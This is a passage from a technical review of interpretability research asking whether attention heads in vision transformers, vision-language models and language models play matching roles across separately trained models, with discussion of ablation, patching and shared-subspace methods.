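Some of these preferences are strong. Ablating head 6 of naver ViT-B lowered row accuracy by 5.2 points and column accuracy by 0.1, while ablating head 2 of DINOv3 lowered them by 0.9 and 9.3. But not all heads specialise. One DINOv3 head mattered about equally for both directions. In naver ViT-S, the head that contributed most to rebuilding by the study's main measure had no clear effect on row or column accuracy, although it was the most important head for classification in the same experiment.

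Row heads therefore appear in three of the models and column heads in two. The missing column heads may not reflect a real difference, because column information in the two naver models recovered to only about a fifth of its normal level, compared with almost half for rows. That left less column information for a column head to affect.

The architecture also makes it less surprising that several models learn heads that favour either rows or columns, because rotary encoding gives every head the row and column positions separately. Row heads would be stronger evidence of convergence in models that receive position as a single vector, but Mannes and colleagues didn't run the head experiment on those models.

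Another problem is that the experiment tested heads in groups of six. "Head 6" means head 6 in each of the last six layers, and these six heads share no weights. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the groups are too. One strong row head in a single layer could make its whole group look specialised, and a row head and a column head in the same group could hide each other's specialisation. Mannes and colleagues suggest masking single heads in single layers, which would fix this.

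The models also differ in how much they rely on a single head number to bring in position. Nearby patches normally have similar activations, and Mannes and colleagues measured how much of this spatial structure disappeared from the early layers when they switched off the rotations of one head number throughout the network. Doing this to the most important head number removed 31% of the structure in naver ViT-B, 46% in reg1-gap, 71% in naver ViT-S and 88% in DINOv3. Two models could therefore both have heads that bring in position, while one relies on a single head number and the other on several.

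### Visual heads in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the image encoder turns the image into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. Most studies examine which of the language model's heads attend to the visual tokens.

In an early study, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) had nine versions of the LLaVA model count objects in pictures. They recorded how much each head attended to the image while the model produced its answer, and how concentrated that attention was. Heads that attended strongly to the image, which they call visual heads, clustered in certain layers. The heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between models of the same family and below 0.1 between families. They attribute the low correlation between families to different pretraining.

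Neither number is strong evidence about whether separate training runs produce the same heads. Models in the same family share an underlying language model. Three of the 7B versions, for instance, started from Vicuna-v1.5, so their visual heads are in the same positions because the heads existed before visual training began. The low correlation between families is expected because the order of heads is arbitrary, as with the text retrieval scores of Wu and colleagues.

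Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, made a stronger claim, describing the sparse organisation of functions across heads as universal. They split 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 steps and labelled each step with one of eight mental functions, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic. For every head and function, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether a step needed that function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads reached an accuracy above 0.9 for any function. They found similarly sparse patterns in six models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, with fairly high correlations between models.

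The correlations may come from layers rather than individual heads. Jiang and colleagues gave each classifier a head's output together with the average output of all heads in its layer. If a layer as a whole carries information about arithmetic, every head in it will score highly for it. Two models whose layers specialise at similar depths would then have correlated scores even if their heads had nothing in common. Repeating the comparison after subtracting each layer's average score would show how much agreement remains.

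Ablations are also evidence against a simple reading of "universal", because the same procedure found heads that were essential in one model but dispensable in two others. Jiang and colleagues suppressed the heads that scored highest for recognising objects and scenes, then tested the models on 200 questions that require outside knowledge about a picture. Accuracy fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, stayed at 55% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and rose from 51% to 53% in InternVL3-8B.

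Different models do seem to concentrate much of their visual work in a few heads. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied moments in a long chain of reasoning when attention to the image rises again, and found that a small set of heads explains most of the effect of these moments on the answer. The sparse maps of Jiang and colleagues also suggest this concentration, but neither result suggests that the same heads are involved in every model.

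### Image retrieval heads and inherited weights

The closest agreement between models comes from Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*. They showed models five or six photographs separated by irrelevant text, then asked which of four captions described the picture containing, for example, a zebra. All four captions mentioned a zebra, so the model had to find the right photograph first.

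Park and colleagues added up each head's attention from the last mention of "zebra" to each photograph, and counted the head as correct if the right photograph received the most. Chance is 18%, and the typical head scored about 20%. The best head, head 10 of layer 21, scored between 87% and 92% in all four models they tested. On a separate benchmark with ten photographs per question, the same head picked the right photograph 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP.

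Park and colleagues call the high-scoring heads "pointer heads". The four models were the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each with 36 layers of 32 heads. The next table compares the models' pointer scores at the same layer and head number, without any matching.

| Models compared | Same language model? | Rank correlation | Shared top-100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 0.92 | 86 |
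| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B | Yes | 0.93 | 80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and InternVL3.5-4B | No | 0.95 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 0.94 | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 0.92 | 82 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 0.90 | 75 |

Two random sets of 100 heads out of 1,152 would share only about nine. But as Park and colleagues note, the two 8B models share a language model, and so do the two 4B models, so the first two rows don't show that separate training runs rediscover the same heads. The models in each pair differ in their image encoders and training data, so the rows do show the narrower result that when two developers trained the same language model on images in different ways, both models ended up using the same heads to pick out a picture.

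Those heads may have performed a similar function before any visual training. A head that retrieves the relevant sentence from a long text might need little change to retrieve the relevant photograph. A text retrieval test on the original language model would show whether head 10 of layer 21 was already a retrieval head.

The other four rows are more puzzling because the 4B and 8B language models are different networks, yet their scores agree about as well as those of models built on the same network. The heads' similar depth can't explain this. Between 71 and 82 of each model's top 100 pointer heads lie in ten middle layers, which contain 320 heads. If two unrelated models each had 75 pointer heads there, spread evenly across the layers but in random order, they would share about $75^2/320 \approx 18$ by number, plus perhaps one elsewhere. They actually share 75 to 85.

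Training is as likely to produce a given head at position 10 as at position 11, so the matching head order in the two sizes must have a common source. Most likely, the 4B and 8B language models share an ancestor, or one was initialized from the other's weights, as with the smaller Llama models. The independence tests of Zhu and colleagues could check this. Until someone runs them, it is safest to count all four models as a single case.

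The same suspicion applies to earlier comparisons. If InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL share language models, their predecessors in the study by Jiang and colleagues may also be related, and that study may have compared only two independent families instead of three.

Shared ancestry complicates claims about convergence, but it can help researchers find heads. A researcher who finds an image retrieval head in one vision-language model has a good idea where to look in another built on the same language model, even if a different company released it. Researchers should not expect this to work for a model whose language model was trained separately.

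### How much a visual-head score depends on its definition

Park and colleagues also ranked the heads by their outputs. For each head, they trained a small retriever to identify the target photograph among 1,200 candidates from that head's output alone. The retrievers for the best heads were correct 47% to 60% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 "writer heads" found this way were also among the top 100 pointer heads of the same model. Ablating the heads that appeared on both lists damaged the models' answers most consistently.

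Even when scores use only attention, their results depend heavily on the details. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) varied the images, the question, and the attention source for one such score on Qwen3-VL-8B. The images were comic panels or photographs. The question named either a position ("What is happening in the second panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck."). The attention source, meaning the tokens whose attention the score measures, was the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the generated answer.

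They ranked all the heads by their attention to the correct region and compared the top 100 under different choices.

| What changed | Shared heads, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

The score is thus very repeatable, so if two models have different top heads under identical conditions, measurement noise is unlikely to be the reason. But the list of top heads depends on those conditions, because it contains the heads that attend to the image from certain words after a certain kind of question. Choosing different words replaces about half of the list.

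This makes comparisons between studies unreliable. Bi and colleagues measured attention from the answer, while Park and colleagues measured it from the name of an object in the prompt, so the two studies could list different heads for the same model and both be right. Kadir and Sonntag compared two published scores, one for "gaze heads" and one for "visual retrieval heads", and found that their top 20 lists for Qwen3-VL-8B shared only two heads. In seven other models, the top 100 lists shared from 25 to 86 heads. A reader who saw each score applied to a different model could easily conclude that the models had different visual heads.

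High agreement between models under one score doesn't mean that they would agree under another. Park and colleagues found that different models measured in the same way shared 75 to 86 of their top 100 heads. But when Kadir and Sonntag measured a single model from two attention sources, the two top-100 lists shared a median of only 49 heads. Anyone claiming that visual heads recur should therefore show it for several attention sources and types of question, or specify which source and type the claim applies to.

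The choice of source also determines whether the selected heads affect the model's answers. Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set of 100 heads from attending to the image and asked the model to identify what the image showed. When they blocked heads found by asking for an object and measuring attention from the words of the question, the probability of the right answer fell by about 0.12 more than it did on unrelated images. The effect was close to zero for heads found from the last token of the prompt. Last-token heads could therefore recur across models even if those models don't need them for this task.

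### Why the vision evidence is weaker than the language evidence

Bali and colleagues and Trott provide the strongest evidence for language models, using training runs that differ only in their seed. But the studies of head roles in vision transformers compare single released models that differ in training data, objective and sometimes size. When two of these models don't share a head, any of these differences could be the reason.

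Language research also has sharper definitions, such as the random-token test for induction heads. "Attends to the image" and "carries information about object recognition" are much looser descriptions that many unrelated heads could fit. Row heads come closest to having a specific job, but the evidence for them comes from only four models and from groups of heads that have only a number in common.

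The evidence on vision-language models mainly lacks independent cases. A modest correlation between two models built on unrelated language models would be stronger evidence of convergence than the near-perfect agreement among Park and colleagues' four models, if researchers had matched the heads first.

The vision evidence would be fairly easy to improve. Small vision transformers take little compute to train, and attention patterns can be compared directly between models with the same patch grid. A study could train ten of them from different seeds and another ten with a different objective, match the heads on one set of images, and score the pairs on another. This would separate the effect of the seed from that of the training objective, which is not possible with the released models.

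## Do matched heads do the same work?

Two heads with the same attention pattern can still copy different information or play different roles. Researchers test this by interfering with the heads and measuring what the model can no longer do.

### What similar attention leaves open

According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), how much a token contributes to a head's output depends on the attention it gets and on the length and direction of the vector the head copies from it. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, copying (3, 1) from the first and (−1, 1) from the second. Its output is the average of the two vectors, (1, 1). The first token accounts for all of this output and the second for none, because (−1, 1) is at right angles to (1, 1). If a head in another model had the same attention but copied (−1, 1) from the first token and (3, 1) from the second, its output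 would come entirely from the second token.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained selected heads in vision-language models to make the models better at comparing images. As a control, it trained other heads with matching attention. In three of four comparisons, the control heads did about as well as random heads, and in the fourth they closed about 40% of the gap between random and selected heads. The control heads came from any layer, so some may have failed because of their position in the network rather than because of what they copy.

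Backup heads are another problem, because they can hide the effect of removing a head. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57, and three "name-mover" heads help produce the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the margin fell by only 0.28 because eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In a model without such backups, removing identical name-movers would do far more damage.

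A search based on activity could also falsely match a name-mover in one model with a backup in another. Gong and colleagues identified backups almost as well by looking for heads that are active together with the name-movers as by their own ablation method (0.93 against 0.94, where 0.5 is chance).

### Ablation, patching and their controls

To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on some other text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these replacements differ in strength in ways nobody controls. For a component with a single activation value, they place every replacement $v$ on one scale:

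$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on two prompts with opposite answers, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on the current one. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives normal operation, $\lambda = 0$ removes the signal, and $\lambda = -1$ reverses it.

Suppose a component in model A has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, while its counterpart in model B has the values 1 and −1. In both models, the two values differ by 2. On a true statement, setting B's component to zero gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the signal. Setting A's to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which is below the value for a false statement. The ablation would damage A more, even though the two components do the same job.

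Ahmad and colleagues also dispute that backups switch on when something fails. They think these components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that their opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fit this linear pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both a growing backup response and fading opposition as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time. By the tenth removal, the heads that normally suppress copying had almost stopped doing so. On either account, the damage from an ablation depends on the rest of the model as well as on the head.

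In patching, researchers run a model on an intact prompt and a corrupted one, then copy a head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run. If this restores the right answer, the head's output carries information needed to produce it.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) transplanted the outputs of three heads between models fine-tuned from one base on medical, financial and sports material. In all six pairings of donor and recipient, the transplanted outputs restored the effect of the recipient's own heads, by 59% to 119% on average. This works because the models inherited the same coordinates from their base. For independently trained models, one would first have to fit a single map between their residual streams, but the transplant would then be a strong test of whether two heads are the same.

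Removing any set of heads does some harm, so ablations need a control. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) defines the effect of a set $S$ as

$$E(S) = \bar r - t,$$

where $t$ is the score without $S$ and $\bar r$ is the average score after removing equally many random heads from each layer. If a model scores 50 without its retrieval heads and 70 without random ones, the effect is 20 points, whatever the intact model scored. Matching the layers matters because a few very early heads can do broad damage, as in the Llama models.

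Ablating a single random draw of heads may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random ablations with eight more draws. The results for OLMo 1B stayed within about one percentage point, but those for Pythia 1B's induction layers depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

### Retrieval heads in three models

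In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML workshop, 2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used ablation to compare retrieval heads across models. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports companies file with the US financial regulator, and ran them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For each task and model, they ranked the retrieval heads, removed the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

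Within each model, the heads chosen for one task were usually needed for others too, which is unsurprising because every task extracts a fact from the same kind of document. Anand and colleagues also tested whether the tasks whose heads did the most damage when removed from one model were the same in another. After they controlled for the number of heads removed, the damage in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The models were more similar in which tasks collapsed, with 18% to 59% of the variation explained.

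They conclude that the models extract facts with different sets of heads but are vulnerable on the same tasks. The correlations do not fully support the first claim. If all eight tasks relied on the same heads within a model, all eight ablations would do the same damage apart from noise, and that noise would not correlate between models even if their heads were identical. The wide spread of damage within each model suggests that something like this may have happened.

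The agreement about which tasks are vulnerable might have little to do with retrieval heads, since any damage may make a model fail at a task it can barely do. Subtracting the effect of random ablations on each task would show how much agreement remains. If each correlation is based on only eight tasks, it would have to explain at least half the variation to be statistically significant.

The patching results are more convincing. Restoring the retrieval heads' normal outputs recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability lost to ablation. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads in the same layers did not. All three models therefore have heads that carry the answer, but nobody has shown which head in one model corresponds to which in another. One could test this by pairing heads across models, then comparing how much ablating each head in a pair hurts performance on each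 of the eight tasks.

Removing the same number of heads from each model can also make the models look more different than they are. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) removed the 20 heads most important for reading text, tables or formulas in images from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. Recall on a separate retrieval test fell from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40. In the later Qwen3-VL, the damage depended more on how many heads were removed. Comparing the two models at only one number of removed heads could therefore miss a role that heads play in both.

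Circuits can differ in their components and still use the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits for common and rare words within the same Pythia models, but these circuits carried out the same copying computation. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits shared all 25 heads that had the induction attention pattern.

### A common attention pattern that matters little

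*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between attention and function in a study of 17 models. The models had to continue abstract patterns of words or symbols. For instance, after three solved examples, a model would see "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" and have to answer "risk".

Pinier and colleagues started with the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs most resembled brain recordings of people doing a similar task. Nine were "novelty heads," which attended mainly to the symbol that appeared only once, and seven were "repetition heads," which attended to repeated symbols. The researchers then grouped each model's 20 most brain-like heads separately and found a novelty-like group in all 17 models and a repetition-like group in 13. The models include many Llama and Qwen variants plus Phi-4, so they represent only about three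 independent families.

To test what the heads do, the researchers removed heads in order of their similarity to each profile and compared the model's accuracy with its average accuracy after five random removals of the same number of heads. They repeated the test with heads ranked in other ways. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy beyond that caused by random removal, averaged over the models.

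| Heads removed first | Extra loss compared with random heads | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the answer when patched | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best encoding of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition profile | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty profile | at most 0.3 points | any |

Removing novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random ones. With 30% of the heads removed, the models scored 14 points higher after losing novelty heads than after losing random ones. Removing 800 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads in total, lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas random removal typically lowered it to below 50%.

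This doesn't mean that novelty heads lower accuracy. In the same model, removing the 125 heads with the largest patching effects brought accuracy below chance. A random set of 800 would include about 20 of those heads, so removing any set that mostly avoids them will look harmless by comparison. As Pinier and colleagues point out, the random heads also came from the whole network without matching the novelty heads' layers, and other heads may have compensated for the ones removed.

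The result was not limited to one task. On seven of eight further tasks, which included retrieval and ordinary prose, removing novelty heads did less damage than a typical random removal. On the other task, the damage was within the random range. The novelty profile is also so common that its recurrence is not very informative, since about 47% of all heads across the models matched the template.

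Some heads that matter also attend to the symbol that appears once. In five of the eight patterns, this symbol is the right answer, and the heads with the largest patching effects tended to attend to it. Matching heads by attention could pair an essential head with one that has little effect. Pinier and colleagues suggest that novelty attention may be a by-product of the softmax, which makes every head attend to something even when its output has little influence. This doesn't explain why so many heads favour the symbol that appears once.

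### Different heads with the same total

The tests so far have treated each head as a unit and examined what it does. But if two models divide one computation differently among their heads, no pairing of heads will be right. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, from 2026, studies this possibility in transformers trained on factored sequence processes, in which several hidden processes run independently and each token reflects the state of all of them. For example, one process might control a token's colour and another its shape.

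Such models keep the processes apart in their activations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that training gives each one its own set of directions, at right angles to the others, even when the residual stream has plenty of room. One might expect each process to get its own head too, but the task requires only that the heads add up to the right total. In the simplest case, where each process $f$ occupies one direction and head $h$ copies it with strength $u^h_f$, the total that position $i$ gets from position $j$ is

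$$E^f_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\,u^h_f.$$

Suppose a position reads from two earlier tokens. To predict the next colour, it must weight the first token's colour by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2. To predict the next shape, it must weight each token's shape by 0.5. Two training runs could solve this as follows.

| | Attention to the two tokens | Colour strength | Shape strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, head 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
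| Run 1, head 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 2, head 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Run 2, head 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In run 2, the colour of the first token has a weight of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, and its shape has a weight of $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The weights for the second token also match those in run 1, so the layers in the two runs add identical vectors to the residual stream. Yet removing head 1 has different effects. In run 1, it deletes all the colour information and none of the shape information, while in run 2 it deletes most of the colour and some of the shape.

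The study's measure of "effective subspace attention" follows the same idea by combining attention patterns with what the heads copy. It can therefore recover the shared total even when no single attention pattern makes sense. In the trained models, some heads specialised in one process, some worked together on one, and others contributed to several. This division of work depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the eigenvalues of the processes, which determine how the influence of past tokens fades.

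The eigenvalues affect how many heads the model needs. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, a token's influence halves with each step into the past, and one head can supply those weights. With −0.5, the influence also changes sign at each step. Attention weights are never negative, so the model needs one head to add the even steps and another to subtract the odd ones. Two processes that fade at the same rate can share a single head.

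### Do real models spread a computation over several heads?

It is harder to tell whether heads share work in natural text, because the underlying processes are unknown. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained simplified substitutes for attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each substitute had 100,000 features, and each feature moved one kind of information using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

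Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. Describing the heads of layers 4 and 10 together took about half as many active features as describing each layer separately. They saw this as significant evidence that models spread computations across heads and layers, but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

The single-head version was bound to do somewhat worse because it had fewer parameters. The unrestricted features could also subtract one head's attention pattern from another's, which no real head can do, so their better fit doesn't prove that the model computes with these features. Some features did correspond to familiar heads, since those for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

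A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still suspected such sharing but had no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They had better evidence that the right unit can be smaller than a head, such as the head they described that handles years, word pieces and line breaks. A head can do several jobs on its own because it writes in many directions, whereas an MLP neuron writes in only one, so later layers can separate the head's jobs. *Beyond Components* also splits heads into separate directions and finds several independent computations inside a single head.

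The clearest candidate for a shared computation comes from a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that could each span all the heads in a layer. In one layer, a single query piece and a single key piece produced attention to recent tokens in most of the heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

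These heads overlapped in what they read from the residual stream about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less, so they seem to carry different information about the same recent tokens. This isn't quite the example Luger and colleagues want, because one of the heads is recognisable on its own as a previous-token head. Other computations were more concentrated. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" in "there is" was mostly in one head, with a smaller part in a second.

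### Shared subspaces instead of shared heads

Another approach is to give up on heads and look for the smallest part of a model's activity that a task needs. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, collects a layer's activations on many inputs in a matrix $H$ and the sensitivity of the output to each activation in a matrix $J$. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that are both active and influential:

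$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The strongest of these, mapped back into the layer, form the "algorithmic core". Ideally, the model can still do the task when only the core is left, and can't do it when the core is removed.

The first test used three one-layer transformers trained from different seeds on sequences of four symbols, where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their weights were almost completely different. Each had a three-dimensional core within a 64-dimensional layer. The cores barely overlapped (0.02 to 0.04), but after a linear change of coordinates they correlated at about 0.99.

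Neither result is very surprising. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by $3/64 \approx 0.05$ on average, so unrelated coordinate systems would produce an overlap this low. The task almost guarantees the high correlation, because a model only has to track which of four symbols is current, and four points centred on their mean span at most three dimensions. The model doesn't need to read from any other position, so the experiment provides no evidence about attention heads.

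The results for six pretrained language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families are more informative. In each model, a single direction late in the network controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and reversing it reversed the model's preference. Prompts' positions along this direction correlated across families at 0.62 to 0.94. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman accounted for whether the subject and a distracting noun were singular or plural, so those labels alone don't explain the similarity.

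For the "Mary and John" task, Schiffman found two linked cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence. They had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, and removing both brought performance close to chance. A linear map fitted within each model explained, on average, 77% of the second core's response to a change in the first. A map taken from another model explained 60% after the activations were aligned, and about 0% when the alignment was shuffled. This is good evidence for a shared computational step, because the map describes how one state leads to another.

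Still, both cores are in the residual stream, and their agreement doesn't show how the heads divide the work. The same is true of the similar residual streams of models trained from different seeds. Earlier researchers traced this task to 26 heads in GPT-2 small, and another model could use quite different ones.

### What the softmax rules out

The two-head example depends on attention weights that stay the same on every text. But each head has its own softmax, so a model can't divide changing attention patterns freely. Suppose that head 1 of run 1 responds to the words, and on a new text it puts 0.05 of its attention on the first token and 0.95 on the second. Head 2 stays at 0.5 and 0.5. If the heads of run 2 keep their copying strengths, their weights $a$ and $b$ on the first token must satisfy

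$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.05, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.5.$$

The only solution is $a = -0.1$ and $b = 0.65$. A softmax can't produce a negative weight, so run 2 can't imitate run 1 on this text. If head 1 of run 1 had moved only to 0.2 and 0.8, the solution would have been $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, which is possible.

Sharp attention that changes with the words therefore ties a computation to particular heads. The case for matching heads is strongest for computations like induction, which use this kind of attention. It is also stronger when a model has few spare heads, which is when the contravariance theorem predicts a match. Attention that is broad or depends only on position leaves more freedom in how heads divide the work. If several heads read from the previous token, for example, the softmax does not restrict how they divide what they copy. Bushnaq and colleagues found this kind of behaviour spread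 over a layer.

Competition between tokens is another reason to keep the head as a unit. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a score of 6, B a score of 3 and one other token a score of 0. A then gets 95% of the attention when it is present, and B gets 95% when it isn't. A separate head that gave a high score only to B would attend to B in both cases, so the rule requires A and B to compete in the same softmax. Luger and colleagues say it is an open question how often heads use such rules, since they analyzed one pair of tokens at a time and would have missed them.
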